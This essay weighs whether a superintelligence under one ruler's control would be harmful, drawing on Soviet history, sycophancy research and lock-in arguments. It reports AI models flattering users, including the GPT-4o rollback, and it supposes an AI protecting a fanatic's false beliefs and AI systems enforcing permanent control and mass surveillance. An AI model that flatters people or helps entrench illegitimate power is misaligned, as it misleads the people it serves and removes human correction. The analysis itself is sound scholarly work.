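Suppose a ruler has a 20% chance of being right about a decision, and officials always agree when the ruler is right. If they are too frightened ever to disagree, their agreement leaves the chance at 20%, so the ruler learns nothing from it. If they agree only 5% of the time when the ruler is wrong, their agreement raises the chance to 83%.

In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted his country to triple its meat production to match America's. Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, had produced 48,400 tons in 1958, and its party conference promised 75,000 for 1959. According to *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013), an official then arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to promise 150,000. The regional party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed.

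By October 1959, the region clearly didn't have enough cattle. At an emergency meeting, Larionov called on the district leaders by name, and one after another they promised to meet the target, though nobody asked them how. When a finance official raised the question of deception, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window. A special commission seized livestock from farms and private owners, and officials recorded transactions in which no goods changed hands. In December, Ryazan announced that it had produced 150,000 tons, but the true figure was 60,000. The fraud left the region's collective farms with debts of almost 350 million roubles. Larionov killed himself the following September, just before he was due to lose his post.

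Herd uses this case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* to argue that bad information, incompetence and greed caused most of the suffering under dictatorships. A loyal superintelligence would have no career or family to protect, so it would have no reason to lie out of fear. It would also know far better than any official how quickly a region could raise cattle.

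Gorlizki's research partly supports him. In Kirov, a similar region, another bullying leader also tried to lead the country in meat production, but officials there falsified much less. Gorlizki attributes the difference to personal ties within Larionov's circle, whose members had worked together for more than a decade and trusted one another enough to risk lying together. If a superintelligence ran the farms and kept the records, no such circle could hide the results.

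But a lack of information was only part of Khrushchev's problem. In Herd's account, a regional leader assured Khrushchev that he could triple production, whereas in Gorlizki's, Moscow asked him to triple it. Khrushchev's economists had also warned him that his meat target was unrealistic, according to a London School of Economics article (LSE 2023). Officials in Moscow later received signs of the fraud in Ryazan and ignored them. Khrushchev might have taken the economists' warning more seriously from a superintelligence that was nearly always right, or he might have told it to be less negative.

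### Whether rulers would choose a yes-man

Cousin_it expects rulers to want an AI that agrees with them, because they have always wanted yes-men. He argues that a ruler advised by such an AI could lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important or less real. As evidence, he cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does.

That demand shows that officials want obedience, which is different from flattery. A general may insist that his staff carry out every order and still want them to warn him when an attack will fail. An intent-aligned AI could both obey and give such warnings. Cousin_it's argument therefore also depends on the claim that rulers would rather hear agreeable falsehoods than get what they want.

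Herd doubts that a superintelligence would flatter anyone by accident, because it could hardly plan or invent well without distinguishing truth from wishful thinking. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and remembering that he had asked would make the illusion harder to sustain than ordinary self-deception. Herd thinks someone able to seize power would probably not be weak enough to ask. Yet he concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect flatterers, and that people's dislike of painful questions would lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic. This considerably weakens his argument, at least for the early years of a ruler's control.

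Companies have already built flattering AI without anyone asking for it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model praised almost anything users said. The company attributed this partly to training that gave more weight to users' ratings of the answers. William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the alarm about sycophancy was justified. He worried that companies might remove the worst cases while their models kept reinforcing people's political and ethical opinions in subtler ways.

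Experiments suggest that flattery can quickly impair people's judgement. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more than other participants trusted a less flattering one.

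In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the flattering chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they thought the one that disagreed was heavily biased. A ruler who sincerely wanted an unbiased adviser might therefore choose one that agreed with him, and so avoid honest advice without intending to deceive himself.

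These experiments used brief conversations and models much weaker than a superintelligence, so they are better evidence of how people respond to flattery than of how future AI will behave. But rulers would probably respond to flattery much as the participants did, and most of them would already have been flattered for years.

### An adviser's character as a design choice

AI developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or simply agree with them. It also rules out using the models for persecution, for mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude goes further by asking it almost never to lie, even to spare someone's feelings, and forbidding it to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic wants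 Claude to refuse such help even to Anthropic, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to take part in a coup.

These documents state what the companies intend, but their models don't always comply. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and a government could train a model without any such rules. A fully intent-aligned AI would, by definition, no longer refuse a ruler's orders. He would have less reason to remove the honesty rule, since he needs true answers to achieve almost anything.

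MacAskill describes a range of possible AI systems, from a mere tool, like a hammer, to an agent that pursues only its own goals. A helpful AI adviser asked about an ethical dilemma might work out what the person most wants at the moment, or it might help them examine their values. MacAskill generally prefers the second approach, provided the AI doesn't promote a particular moral theory. He takes seriously the argument that a purely obedient AI is safer because it has no goals that might lead it to seek power, but he thinks only experiments can show whether this is true.

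A few people at a handful of companies now decide how AI advisers behave. MacAskill expects many users to accept guidance on matters where they have no strong views, especially as they come to trust their AI over several years. A ruler might do the same. If his AI were designed to raise objections and he never thought to stop it, he could reflect far more than he would have chosen to.

The adviser could also influence what the ruler concluded from his reflection. One commenter on the 2026 debate notes that an AI might point out contradictions in a ruler's opinions and encourage him to resolve them, but it could just as truthfully tell him that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. He might be content with whichever he tried first. The people who designed the adviser would then have influenced his values, and through him the future, perhaps without intending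 to.

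## How one ruler's preferences could become permanent

In the past, somebody could usually correct a ruler's mistakes, because every ruler eventually died or lost power, and the next one often wanted different things. A superintelligence might remove each of these causes of change.

### What has ended personal rule

Rulers have lost power through death, defeat in war, coups, revolts, and economic failures that left them unable to pay their supporters. Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives, have mostly been short-lived. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers whether such governments could last much longer.

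Caplan thinks how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends on succession. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's view that totalitarian regimes ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because new leaders relaxed their control. In highlights from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that new leaders relax because a totalitarian state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from those rivals or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn demoralises them. He therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government.

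Caplan later argued on Econlib (2009) that if Gorbachev had not attempted reform, strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have kept Soviet Communism in place forever. Nobody can test this, and a harsher leader might still have faced bankruptcy or revolt. North Korea is some evidence for Caplan's view, since the Kim family has twice passed power from father to son and remained in control through a severe famine.

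Research on dictators' deaths seems to contradict him, but it measures whether regimes survive, and a surviving regime can still abandon its former leader's policies. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after coups, civil wars and other kinds of exit. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes the fall of a leader from the fall of the regime, because another member of the ruling group may take over. Khrushchev and Deng were both such insiders, and both reversed much of what their predecessors had done.

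Longer lives alone would not keep most dictators in office much longer. Anders Sandberg, a researcher cited in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), estimated that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age, because other things would still remove him. This is only partly reassuring, because those other things might be removed too. To take invented figures, a ruler with an 8% chance each year of losing power to opponents and a 2% chance of dying rules for 1/0.10, or 10 years, on average. He would rule for 12.5 years without ageing or other natural death, 50 years without opponents, and indefinitely without either.

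### Niyazov's calendar and Ne Win's banknotes

Saparmurat Niyazov, the first president of independent Turkmenistan, called himself Türkmenbaşy, or leader of the Turkmen. In 2002 he renamed January after himself and April after his mother. He banned opera and ballet, and made his book, the *Ruhnama*, compulsory reading in schools. The autocracy continued after he died in office in December 2006, but most of his whims did not last. His successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, restored the old names of the months in 2008 and allowed opera again. Berdimuhamedow also put up a golden statue of himself on horseback and later passed the presidency to his son.

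In September 1987, after Ne Win had ruled Burma for 25 years, his government cancelled the 25-, 35- and 75-kyat banknotes without compensation. People lost much of their savings overnight. The government then issued 45- and 90-kyat notes, probably because both numbers are divisible by nine, which Ne Win considered lucky. Anger at the cancellation contributed to the mass protests of 1988. Ne Win resigned that July, and the army killed thousands of protesters before taking power in its own name. The military government returned to ordinary denominations, such as 50 and 100 kyats, in the 1990s.

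Niyazov's whims ended when he died, and Ne Win lost his position partly because his subjects rebelled. A ruler with a superintelligence might not have to fear death or rebellion.

### Storing a ruler's wishes

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that people could keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but not superintelligence.

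The ruler would first need a record of what he wanted. A written law is a poor record, because we can't ask its author how it applies to something invented after his death. The ruler could instead leave a working copy of his brain on a computer, if that proves possible, or an AI that had questioned him at length about unusual cases.

Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly. Suppose that each stored digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. With three independent copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of

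3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With five copies, the chance of error is about one in 100,000, and it keeps falling exponentially as the number of copies grows. Frequent checks and repairs could therefore preserve the record for as long as the machines kept running. This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the ruler would keep copies all over the world, and eventually on other planets.

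Keeping an AI faithful to the record is harder, because an AI that governs has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and then vote. If they still disagreed, the ruler's institutions could avoid whatever had caused the disagreement, in the most extreme case by stopping all philosophical or technological progress.

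These precautions would also prevent improvement. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can block changes that come from reflection as well as changes nearly anyone would want to avoid. Even values that people would reject after examining them could last if nobody was allowed to examine them.

### Enforcing them without human agents

Past rulers had to rely on soldiers and officials who might disobey. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to understand a constitution and puts that AGI in charge of the police and army. These forces consist of AI systems and robots built to obey the constitution. The dominant power periodically reloads the original AGI to check that later ones have not changed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander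 Hamilton to ask what they meant.

With no human soldiers or officials to win over, plotters could not stage an ordinary coup. People could still try to build weapons in secret, so Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI guard to every person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. After a hundredfold fall, the guards would cost about 7% of 2022 world output, and a smaller share if the economy had grown. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a ruler would need to go so far, because it would probably be enough to stop people from making extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space the ruler did not yet control.

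Few outside events could disrupt the ruler's control. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and an AI civilisation could use nuclear power to survive years without sunlight after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption. The main exceptions are alien civilisations and usable energy eventually running out. MacAskill adds that new inventions would stop upsetting the ruler's plans once there was little left to invent.

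Some of these steps are better supported than others. The case for accurate storage is strong because engineers already use error correction. Finnveden and colleagues also regard the argument about outside disruption as solid, but they assume that a ruler or government already dominates the world and can make any number of loyal AI systems. They are less sure that people can build such systems and keep their goals stable. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless aliens interfere. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to create such a society.

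### A ruler who does not die

The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo. Possible explanations include better medicine and better methods of holding on to power. If superintelligence led to treatments that stopped ageing, or to digital copies of human minds, a ruler might never need a successor.

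MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and making every member of the Politburo, the police and the army a copy of himself. He thinks this regime could last indefinitely if outsiders didn't interfere. But Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed because he distrusted them, and each copy would know that the others thought like him. Obedient AI systems with no wish to rule would be safer for him than copies of himself.

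A ruler could also change what his subjects want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and he thinks people could eventually choose the preferences of their biological children too. Subjects designed to love the ruler would not need watching. They would not dissent even in secret, as some people do under most dictatorships, so no later generation would tell the ruler he was wrong.

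A ruler who lives for a very long time can still change his mind, but no successor replaces him, so any improvement has to come from him. Mary I of England restored Catholicism and had Protestants burned. If she had lived for a thousand years, English Protestants would have had to convert her to undo this, but she died in 1558 after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth made the country Protestant again.

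### What a frozen preference would cost

Many permanent preferences would hardly matter. Herd imagines a ruler called Sam who makes everyone celebrate Samday each week and Samfest each year. People could have wonderful lives with a silly calendar, as long as Sam did not punish those who laughed at it. Similarly, Ne Win's use of his lucky numbers for banknotes did little harm in itself, but people suffered because the government cancelled the notes they already had.

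Bans on particular ways of living vary much more in how much value they waste. If 5% of people would have been happiest living in a way the ruler forbids, and the best alternative is 90% as good for them, the ban wastes 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of the value of everyone's lives. On many moral views, it also wrongs the people affected. A ban on digital minds might seem to the ruler like a modest defence of tradition, but on the total view it could waste nearly all the value of the future, because the same resources could support many more digital lives than biological ones.

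Excluding some beings from moral concern could make the total value of the future negative, even if every human sincerely called it a paradise. Suppose each human has a life worth 1 unit and is served by 1,000 digital workers whose lives are slightly bad, at −0.01 each. The total for each human and their workers is 1 − 10 = −9.

Leaving most resources unused could reduce the future's value almost to zero, though it would not make it negative. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, which is at most one ten-millionth of the stars humanity might reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, a ruler who filled the Milky Way with happy people and made everything beyond it a nature reserve would achieve at most that fraction of the possible value.

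If a ruler renamed the months, his subjects would notice at once because they would use the new names every day, and they could complain. Nobody would complain about galaxies left empty, and digital workers might have no way to complain about anything. A mistaken assumption can also affect every decision the ruler's AI makes for him, whereas he issues only a limited number of decrees.

MacAskill's ghosts have a similar weakness. Madison enslaved more than a hundred people, and an AGI that consulted him about who had a right to freedom would probably have preserved slavery until somebody amended the constitution. Good intentions don't remove this danger. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures are like, so committing to any particular vision now would be a great mistake.

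### Whether rulers would bind themselves

Herd thinks a ruler would probably avoid such a commitment. He argues that people don't usually prevent themselves from changing their minds, and that a secure ruler who did so would give up freedom for no reason.

Some experimental evidence supports him. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank customers in the Philippines a savings account that paid no extra interest and blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. Most people declined to bind themselves even for a limited time, but about 28% accepted. They saw some benefit in restricting their own choices, even though only their savings were at stake.

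Religion and ideology can provide much stronger reasons to make one's views permanent. MacAskill gives the examples of a zealot who makes himself forever certain that his religion is true and a partisan who proves his loyalty by making his support for his party irrevocable. Someone who thinks doubt is a sin would not regard losing the ability to doubt as a loss of freedom. Monks and nuns have taken lifelong vows for centuries, but unlike the zealot, they could still change their minds, and many later left their orders.

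In a comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a critic disagrees with MacAskill and argues that self-modification and the design of new beings would make the world less stable. This is plausible if people use these abilities freely, because a ruler who can quickly change his values might change them often. But some changes prevent further changes. If a ruler has even a 0.1% chance each year of making such a change, he has a 63% chance of making one within a thousand years.

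Even thoughtful people have a reason to bind the future if they fear that values will drift. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect its principle of human dignity, because its drafters had seen what a government could do without such limits. MacAskill observes that failing to lock in one's values might seem reckless if fascists could later take over, and that a fascist would feel the same about liberal democracy. A ruler who believed he had finally understood what was good might also fear that his own values would later change.

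Herd's claim is most convincing for a ruler with no strong creed who enjoys keeping his options open. Even then, it concerns only whether the ruler would bind himself. A ruler can remain free to change his mind while preventing everybody else from changing anything. MacAskill considers this a central case of lock-in, in which the powerful person could alter society at any time but never does. Herd accepts that flatterers and a habit of persisting in bad decisions could, in the short term, produce a loose kind of lock-in.

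### Permanence that nobody planned

A ruler could also make his preferences permanent without anyone having a long-term plan, as MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. The ruler might secure his position for ten years and use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the ruler had a constant 5% chance of losing control in each decade, he would probably lose it within 140 years. But suppose that the chance is 5% in the first ten years, 2.5% in the next twenty, 1.25% in the forty after that, and continues to halve. The chance that he never loses control is then

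(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × … ≈ 90%.

The ruler would have good reasons to take the first steps. AI could compress decades of invention into a few years, so he might need surveillance to stop somebody from releasing an engineered disease. Finnveden and colleagues point out that much of the cost of stability is fixed. Once he had paid for a system to prevent wars and disasters during his own lifetime, he might be able to extend it for thousands of years at little extra cost.

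Space settlement could make a ruler's early choices particularly hard to reverse. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other reachable galaxies at close to the speed of light. If each star system is easy to defend, whoever arrives first may keep it indefinitely. The ruler could design the spacecraft to wait for further instructions when they arrived. If he didn't think of this, they would carry out whatever he wanted at launch.

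## Cruel and fanatical rulers

A ruler who wanted other people to suffer could use spacecraft to spread suffering to other galaxies as easily as a kinder ruler could spread happiness. Few people want this. But the value scale has no minimum, so a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh all the good that better rulers would achieve.

### How rare cases can decide the average

Suppose that any resources able to support the happiest possible lives could support equally intense misery instead. The worst future would then be about as bad as the best one is good, or −1 on the value scale. If one ruler in 100 would create it and the other 99 would each create a future worth 0.5, the expected value is

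0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.485,

and the cruel ruler hardly affects the result. But suppose the other 99 would look after a happy Earth and leave the rest of the universe empty. On views where scale matters, that future might be worth only 0.001, and the expected value falls to

0.99 × 0.001 − 0.01 × 1 ≈ −0.009.

The cruel ruler matters so much here because he uses all the galaxies that the other rulers leave empty. If he tortured people only on Earth, he would do far less harm, measured on the same scale.

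Some people give suffering more weight than happiness, which puts the worst future well below −1. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physics allows. Habryka asked another commenter with similar views to imagine an almost perfect life with a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. The commenter replied that this comparison assumes we can add up good and bad across different people. The reply is fair because the person in Habryka's example also gets the almost perfect life, while a permanent victim gets nothing in return.

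### Malevolent leaders

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) call people "malevolent" if they show clear signs of very high Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. They fear that someone like Hitler or Stalin could control an aligned AI and live forever as a digital mind, with nobody left to restrain any sadistic tendencies.

Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and that Mao enjoyed watching torture. They also cite Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who said that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had tried to kill him. But historians disagree about whether Hitler saw the film, and many specialists distrust the biography of Mao that Althaus and Baumann use. The two also acknowledge that we may notice malevolent traits more readily in leaders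 who did great harm.

Psychopathy tests may miss the most dangerous people. Impulsiveness raises a person's score, but Althaus and Baumann think a callous person is probably more dangerous if they aren't impulsive. Someone with good self-control can avoid prison and has no reason to see a therapist, so nobody may ever test them.

### How common sadism is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people enjoy hurting others. American psychiatrists put sadistic personality disorder in an appendix to their diagnostic manual in 1987 but dropped it in 1994, so researchers have no standard diagnosis to base a count on. Most researchers now treat sadism as a trait that people have to different degrees.

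In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) asked 71 people to choose one of four unpleasant tasks. About 27% chose to kill bugs in a grinding machine, 27% to help someone else kill them, 34% to clean toilets and 13% to endure the pain of ice water. Unknown to the participants, the machine didn't harm the bugs. People with higher sadism scores were more likely to choose killing. Many people don't mind killing insects and would rather do that than clean a toilet, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of people are sadists.

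In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with noise. People with several dark traits did so when it was easy, but only those with high sadism scores would do a boring task first to earn the chance. That result is closer to what matters in a ruler, because it shows a willingness to work to cause someone else discomfort. However, the harm was mild, and the experiment measured a tendency, not how many people would torture someone.

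In 2019, David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian combined eight studies of more than 2,000 people and found that more sadistic people enjoyed aggression more while it lasted but felt worse afterwards. Some of them might therefore be glad to lose the desire to hurt people, while others might keep doing it to regain the pleasure. In a 2017 survey of 1,040 adults in Quebec, Christian Joyal and Julie Carpentier found that about 7% had some interest in sexual sadism. That figure can include people who want only willing partners, so it is a poor estimate of how many people are malevolent.

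Habryka distrusts much of the research on psychopathy, and thinks people are too eager to find others who are categorically evil. He doubts that anyone is indifferent to everybody else, because most biological traits lie on a spectrum. A commenter rightly answers that this spectrum could run from compassion through indifference to pleasure in other people's pain. Another commenter points to people who blackmail children online into hurting themselves and tell one another how much they enjoy it. These cases show that such people exist, but not how common they are among people who could control a superintelligence.

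### Wanting punishment without enjoying it

People can want someone to suffer because they believe he deserves it, even if they take no pleasure in it. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself, and most people hold a mild version of it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of condemning Hitler to endless agony, although he would never want to act on it.

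Some people would punish far more widely. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus later co-wrote, reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. The researchers kept the 1,084 whose answers passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency. They asked whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only respondents who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should endure unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

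Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the researchers asked whether respondents would create such a system themselves, the figures were 7% to 11% in the first three countries and 16% to 23% in the other three.

These figures are probably too high. People who answer online surveys for money may hurry, and some may have treated the question as a chance to condemn evil. In Pakistan, only 13% of the sample passed the checks. Of those who did, 51% wanted to create hell, but only 10.5% gave consistent answers to the other two questions. Deciding to torture real people would also feel very different from answering a question on a screen, though the researchers point out that with a powerful AI, the decision could be almost as easy as answering the survey.

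Agreement with creating hell correlated only weakly with sadism (r = 0.25), so differences in sadism account for about 6% (0.25²) of the differences in people's answers. Orthodox religion doesn't explain the answers well either. In Christianity and Islam, only God may condemn people to hell, so most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous. Most of the British and Chinese respondents were also atheists or agnostics.

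### Whether the wish would survive the truth

If rulers come to prefer the truth, as Habryka expects, they should also give up wishes that depend on false beliefs. A commenter replies that hell may have become part of a zealot's idea of a just world, so he would still want it after he stopped believing in God. Another suggests that someone who controls a superintelligence could regard himself as the god whose judgement counts.

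The survey gives the first reply some support, since it suggests that even people who don't believe in hell may want one. But none of them had reflected for centuries, and knowledge can help people reject the urge to punish. Sapolsky still feels that urge, but he rejects it because of his understanding of what causes human behaviour.

Habryka wondered whether a simple survey could show how many people would want to believe false things even after reflection. The closest evidence is from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, in which more than 90% of people in Pakistan and more than half in Iran said that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. But they think their religion is true, so their answers don't show that they want to believe false things.

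A better reason to doubt that a fanatic would accept the truth is that doing so could be painful. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical theocratic leader who has had thousands of people tortured and executed and then gains control of a superintelligence in 2040. To accept that his faith was false, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI might protect his beliefs to spare him this pain, and he might be grateful.

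### Fanatical ideologies

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, the division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Since 1800, 116 episodes of mass violence have each killed more than 100,000 people, and together they killed about 266 million. The ten worst account for 68% of those deaths, and the researchers consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of them. The researchers aren't historians, and they leave out famines they regard as accidental, including the one during Mao's Great Leap Forward. But their main finding would probably hold even if some episodes were classified differently, because a few enormous atrocities account for most of the deaths.

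The researchers think fanatics are more likely than other malevolent people to want large-scale harm. A selfish sadist mostly cares about his own experience, and others might persuade him to accept something else. A fanatic may want the whole universe to conform to his beliefs and regard any compromise as betrayal. In an online discussion, Althaus adds that fanaticism could matter more once everyone is rich, because people would no longer argue about jobs or prices and their remaining disagreements would be about ultimate values.

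The researchers estimate that 500 million to a billion people are fanatics, which Habryka considers absurd. The researchers describe a fanatic as someone who can't be moved by evidence or opposition, but they count people by much weaker signs, such as telling a pollster that violence in defence of their religion is sometimes justified. Habryka thinks at least a thousand times fewer people fit the full description, because nearly everyone caught up in fanatical movements softens when the people around them change.

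He is right about the count, but his explanation is less reassuring about a ruler, who can choose the people around him. Most Germans abandoned Nazism after the Allies defeated and occupied their country, but under narrow control nobody could defeat the ruler.

### Known enemies and new victims

Habryka's main argument is that cruelty usually has a limited target. A ruler who hates a man called Bob can torture him on Earth while everyone else flourishes. To do comparable harm across the universe, the ruler would have to create trillions of copies of Bob, and he would want to do this only if he thought hurting a copy counted as hurting Bob.

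Suppose that a victim's life is k times as bad as a flourishing life is good. If a ruler tortures 10,000 enemies while 10¹⁵ other people flourish, the harm outweighs the good only if k is more than 100 billion. But if he devotes a fixed share f of all resources to making people suffer, good and harm cancel when

(1 − f) − kf = 0, or f = 1/(1 + k).

Suppose that resources used for cruelty do k times as much harm as the same resources would do good if used well. If k is 1, a ruler would have to use half of all resources for cruelty to cancel the good. If k is 99, 1% would be enough, and further growth would not improve the balance, because the harm would grow in proportion to the good.

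One commenter thinks someone who obsessively hated Bob wouldn't ask whether a copy of Bob was really him. Once Bob was suffering as much as he could, the hater could only feel he was hurting Bob more by making copies. Habryka replies that this sounds like a compulsion that a person would want to lose. The commenter answers that the hater might realize that losing it would end Bob's pain, and so make the hatred permanent. Both outcomes are possible, but the second requires a ruler who has a rare obsession and makes it permanent before it fades.

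A belief in punishment could do more harm than a personal hatred because the ruler wouldn't need to create victims on purpose. If he believed that 1% of people deserved endless pain, his civilisation could grow for ordinary reasons and every generation would include new offenders. Habryka's argument about copies doesn't cover this case. However, many fanatics want to eliminate a group rather than make it suffer forever. The Nazis, for example, wanted a world without Jews. Such a ruler might murder millions or even billions of people, but he would have no reason to create more victims afterwards.

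### Whether such people could win power

Habryka thinks the competition that keeps people with badly disordered minds out of power would also keep out anyone fanatical enough to destroy the future through cruelty. But competition has not kept out fanatics in general. Hitler set out his racial beliefs in *Mein Kampf* eight years before he became chancellor, and Lenin called for a bloody war of extermination in 1906. Fanatics can be practical about armies and alliances while remaining dogmatic about everything else.

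Habryka's argument is stronger against compulsive cruelty, which would distract people from the struggle for power. But one commenter suggests that a person might control such urges until his power was secure, and says that Stalin and the Kims became more brutal as the limits on their power disappeared. If so, security would make rulers more cruel, the opposite of what Herd expects.

Another commenter mentions Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, as someone whose wishes might be terrible even after reflection. Beria took part in torture and raped many women, but he was also an able administrator who ran the Soviet atomic bomb project, so a cruel person can also be competent. After Stalin died in 1953, however, Beria had more than a million prisoners released from the labour camps. He may have done this to win support, but it shows that a man who is cruel to people within his reach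 does not always want millions of others to suffer.

### Minds built for another purpose

A ruler might also cause suffering as a by-product, as factory farms do. Habryka thinks this is unlikely for the same reason he doubts purpose-built admirers would suffer. Animals probably evolved suffering because it was useful to them, and a mind designed from scratch might not need it. Even if suffering made the mind slightly more efficient, a ruler with a tiny amount of compassion would choose a design without it.

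A commenter replies that a tiny amount is enough only if the loss of efficiency is also tiny and the ruler has no other reason to keep the suffering. For example, he might love wild nature and fill planets with animals that starve and eat one another. This objection is good because such a ruler would want real animals, not a more efficient substitute. Habryka's argument is reasonable for digital workers, though nobody knows whether minds can learn without something like pain.

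The argument fails if the ruler wants the suffering itself, because the most efficient design would be the one that suffers most. One commenter expects people who enjoy torture to find it as rich as others find art, and to want more of it for the same reasons. Habryka agrees that this case is much harder to answer, and relies on such people being extremely rare.

### Cruelty in an empty universe

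Even limited cruelty could make the future worse than extinction if a selfish ruler kept only a small population and left the rest of the universe empty. If he had a million contented attendants and 10,000 victims, the total value would be negative if each victim's suffering outweighed the wellbeing of more than 100 attendants (k > 100).

But the total would also be very close to zero on a scale where 1 means billions of flourishing galaxies. This ruler's future would not be better than extinction, and his victims would suffer terribly, but he would lower the expected value hardly more than a ruler who left the universe empty. On the total view, a ruler who spread suffering to other galaxies could lower it far more, even if such rulers were much rarer.

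## Narrow control compared with shared control

A cruel ruler could spread suffering through every galaxy because nobody else would own any of them. If a hundred people shared control, a cruel person among them might have only a hundredth of the resources. But a group of a hundred is far more likely than a single ruler to include somebody cruel.

### How many people hold power

Suppose that each person who might gain control has a 5% chance of wanting to use vast resources well and a 1% chance of being cruel. These figures are invented. If p is the chance for one person, and people's characters are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n people fits the description is

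1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People in control | At least one would use vast resources well | At least one is cruel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

People who seize control together probably won't be this independent. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that they are likely to be a close-knit group from a similar background, such as employees of one AI company. If ten colleagues all think alike, the chance that at least one of them would use vast resources well is still 5%. If they split into two factions whose members think alike, the chance is about 10%. For ten strangers from different parts of the world, it would be much closer to 40%.

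### How the rule for sharing changes the result

A good person in the group can achieve something only if the others allow it. Under majority rule, at least six of the ten would have to want to use the galaxies well, and the chance of that is about three in a million. The chance of a cruel majority is about one in five billion. Majority rule therefore almost eliminates both extremes, so the future would depend on what more ordinary people want.

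A veto for every member would make cruelty even less likely, since all ten would have to accept it. But vetoes also stop good plans. If each member has a 10% chance of objecting to the best plan, the chance that nobody objects is 35% with ten members and about 0.003% with a hundred. If the group can do nothing until everyone agrees, it might leave the galaxies unsettled.

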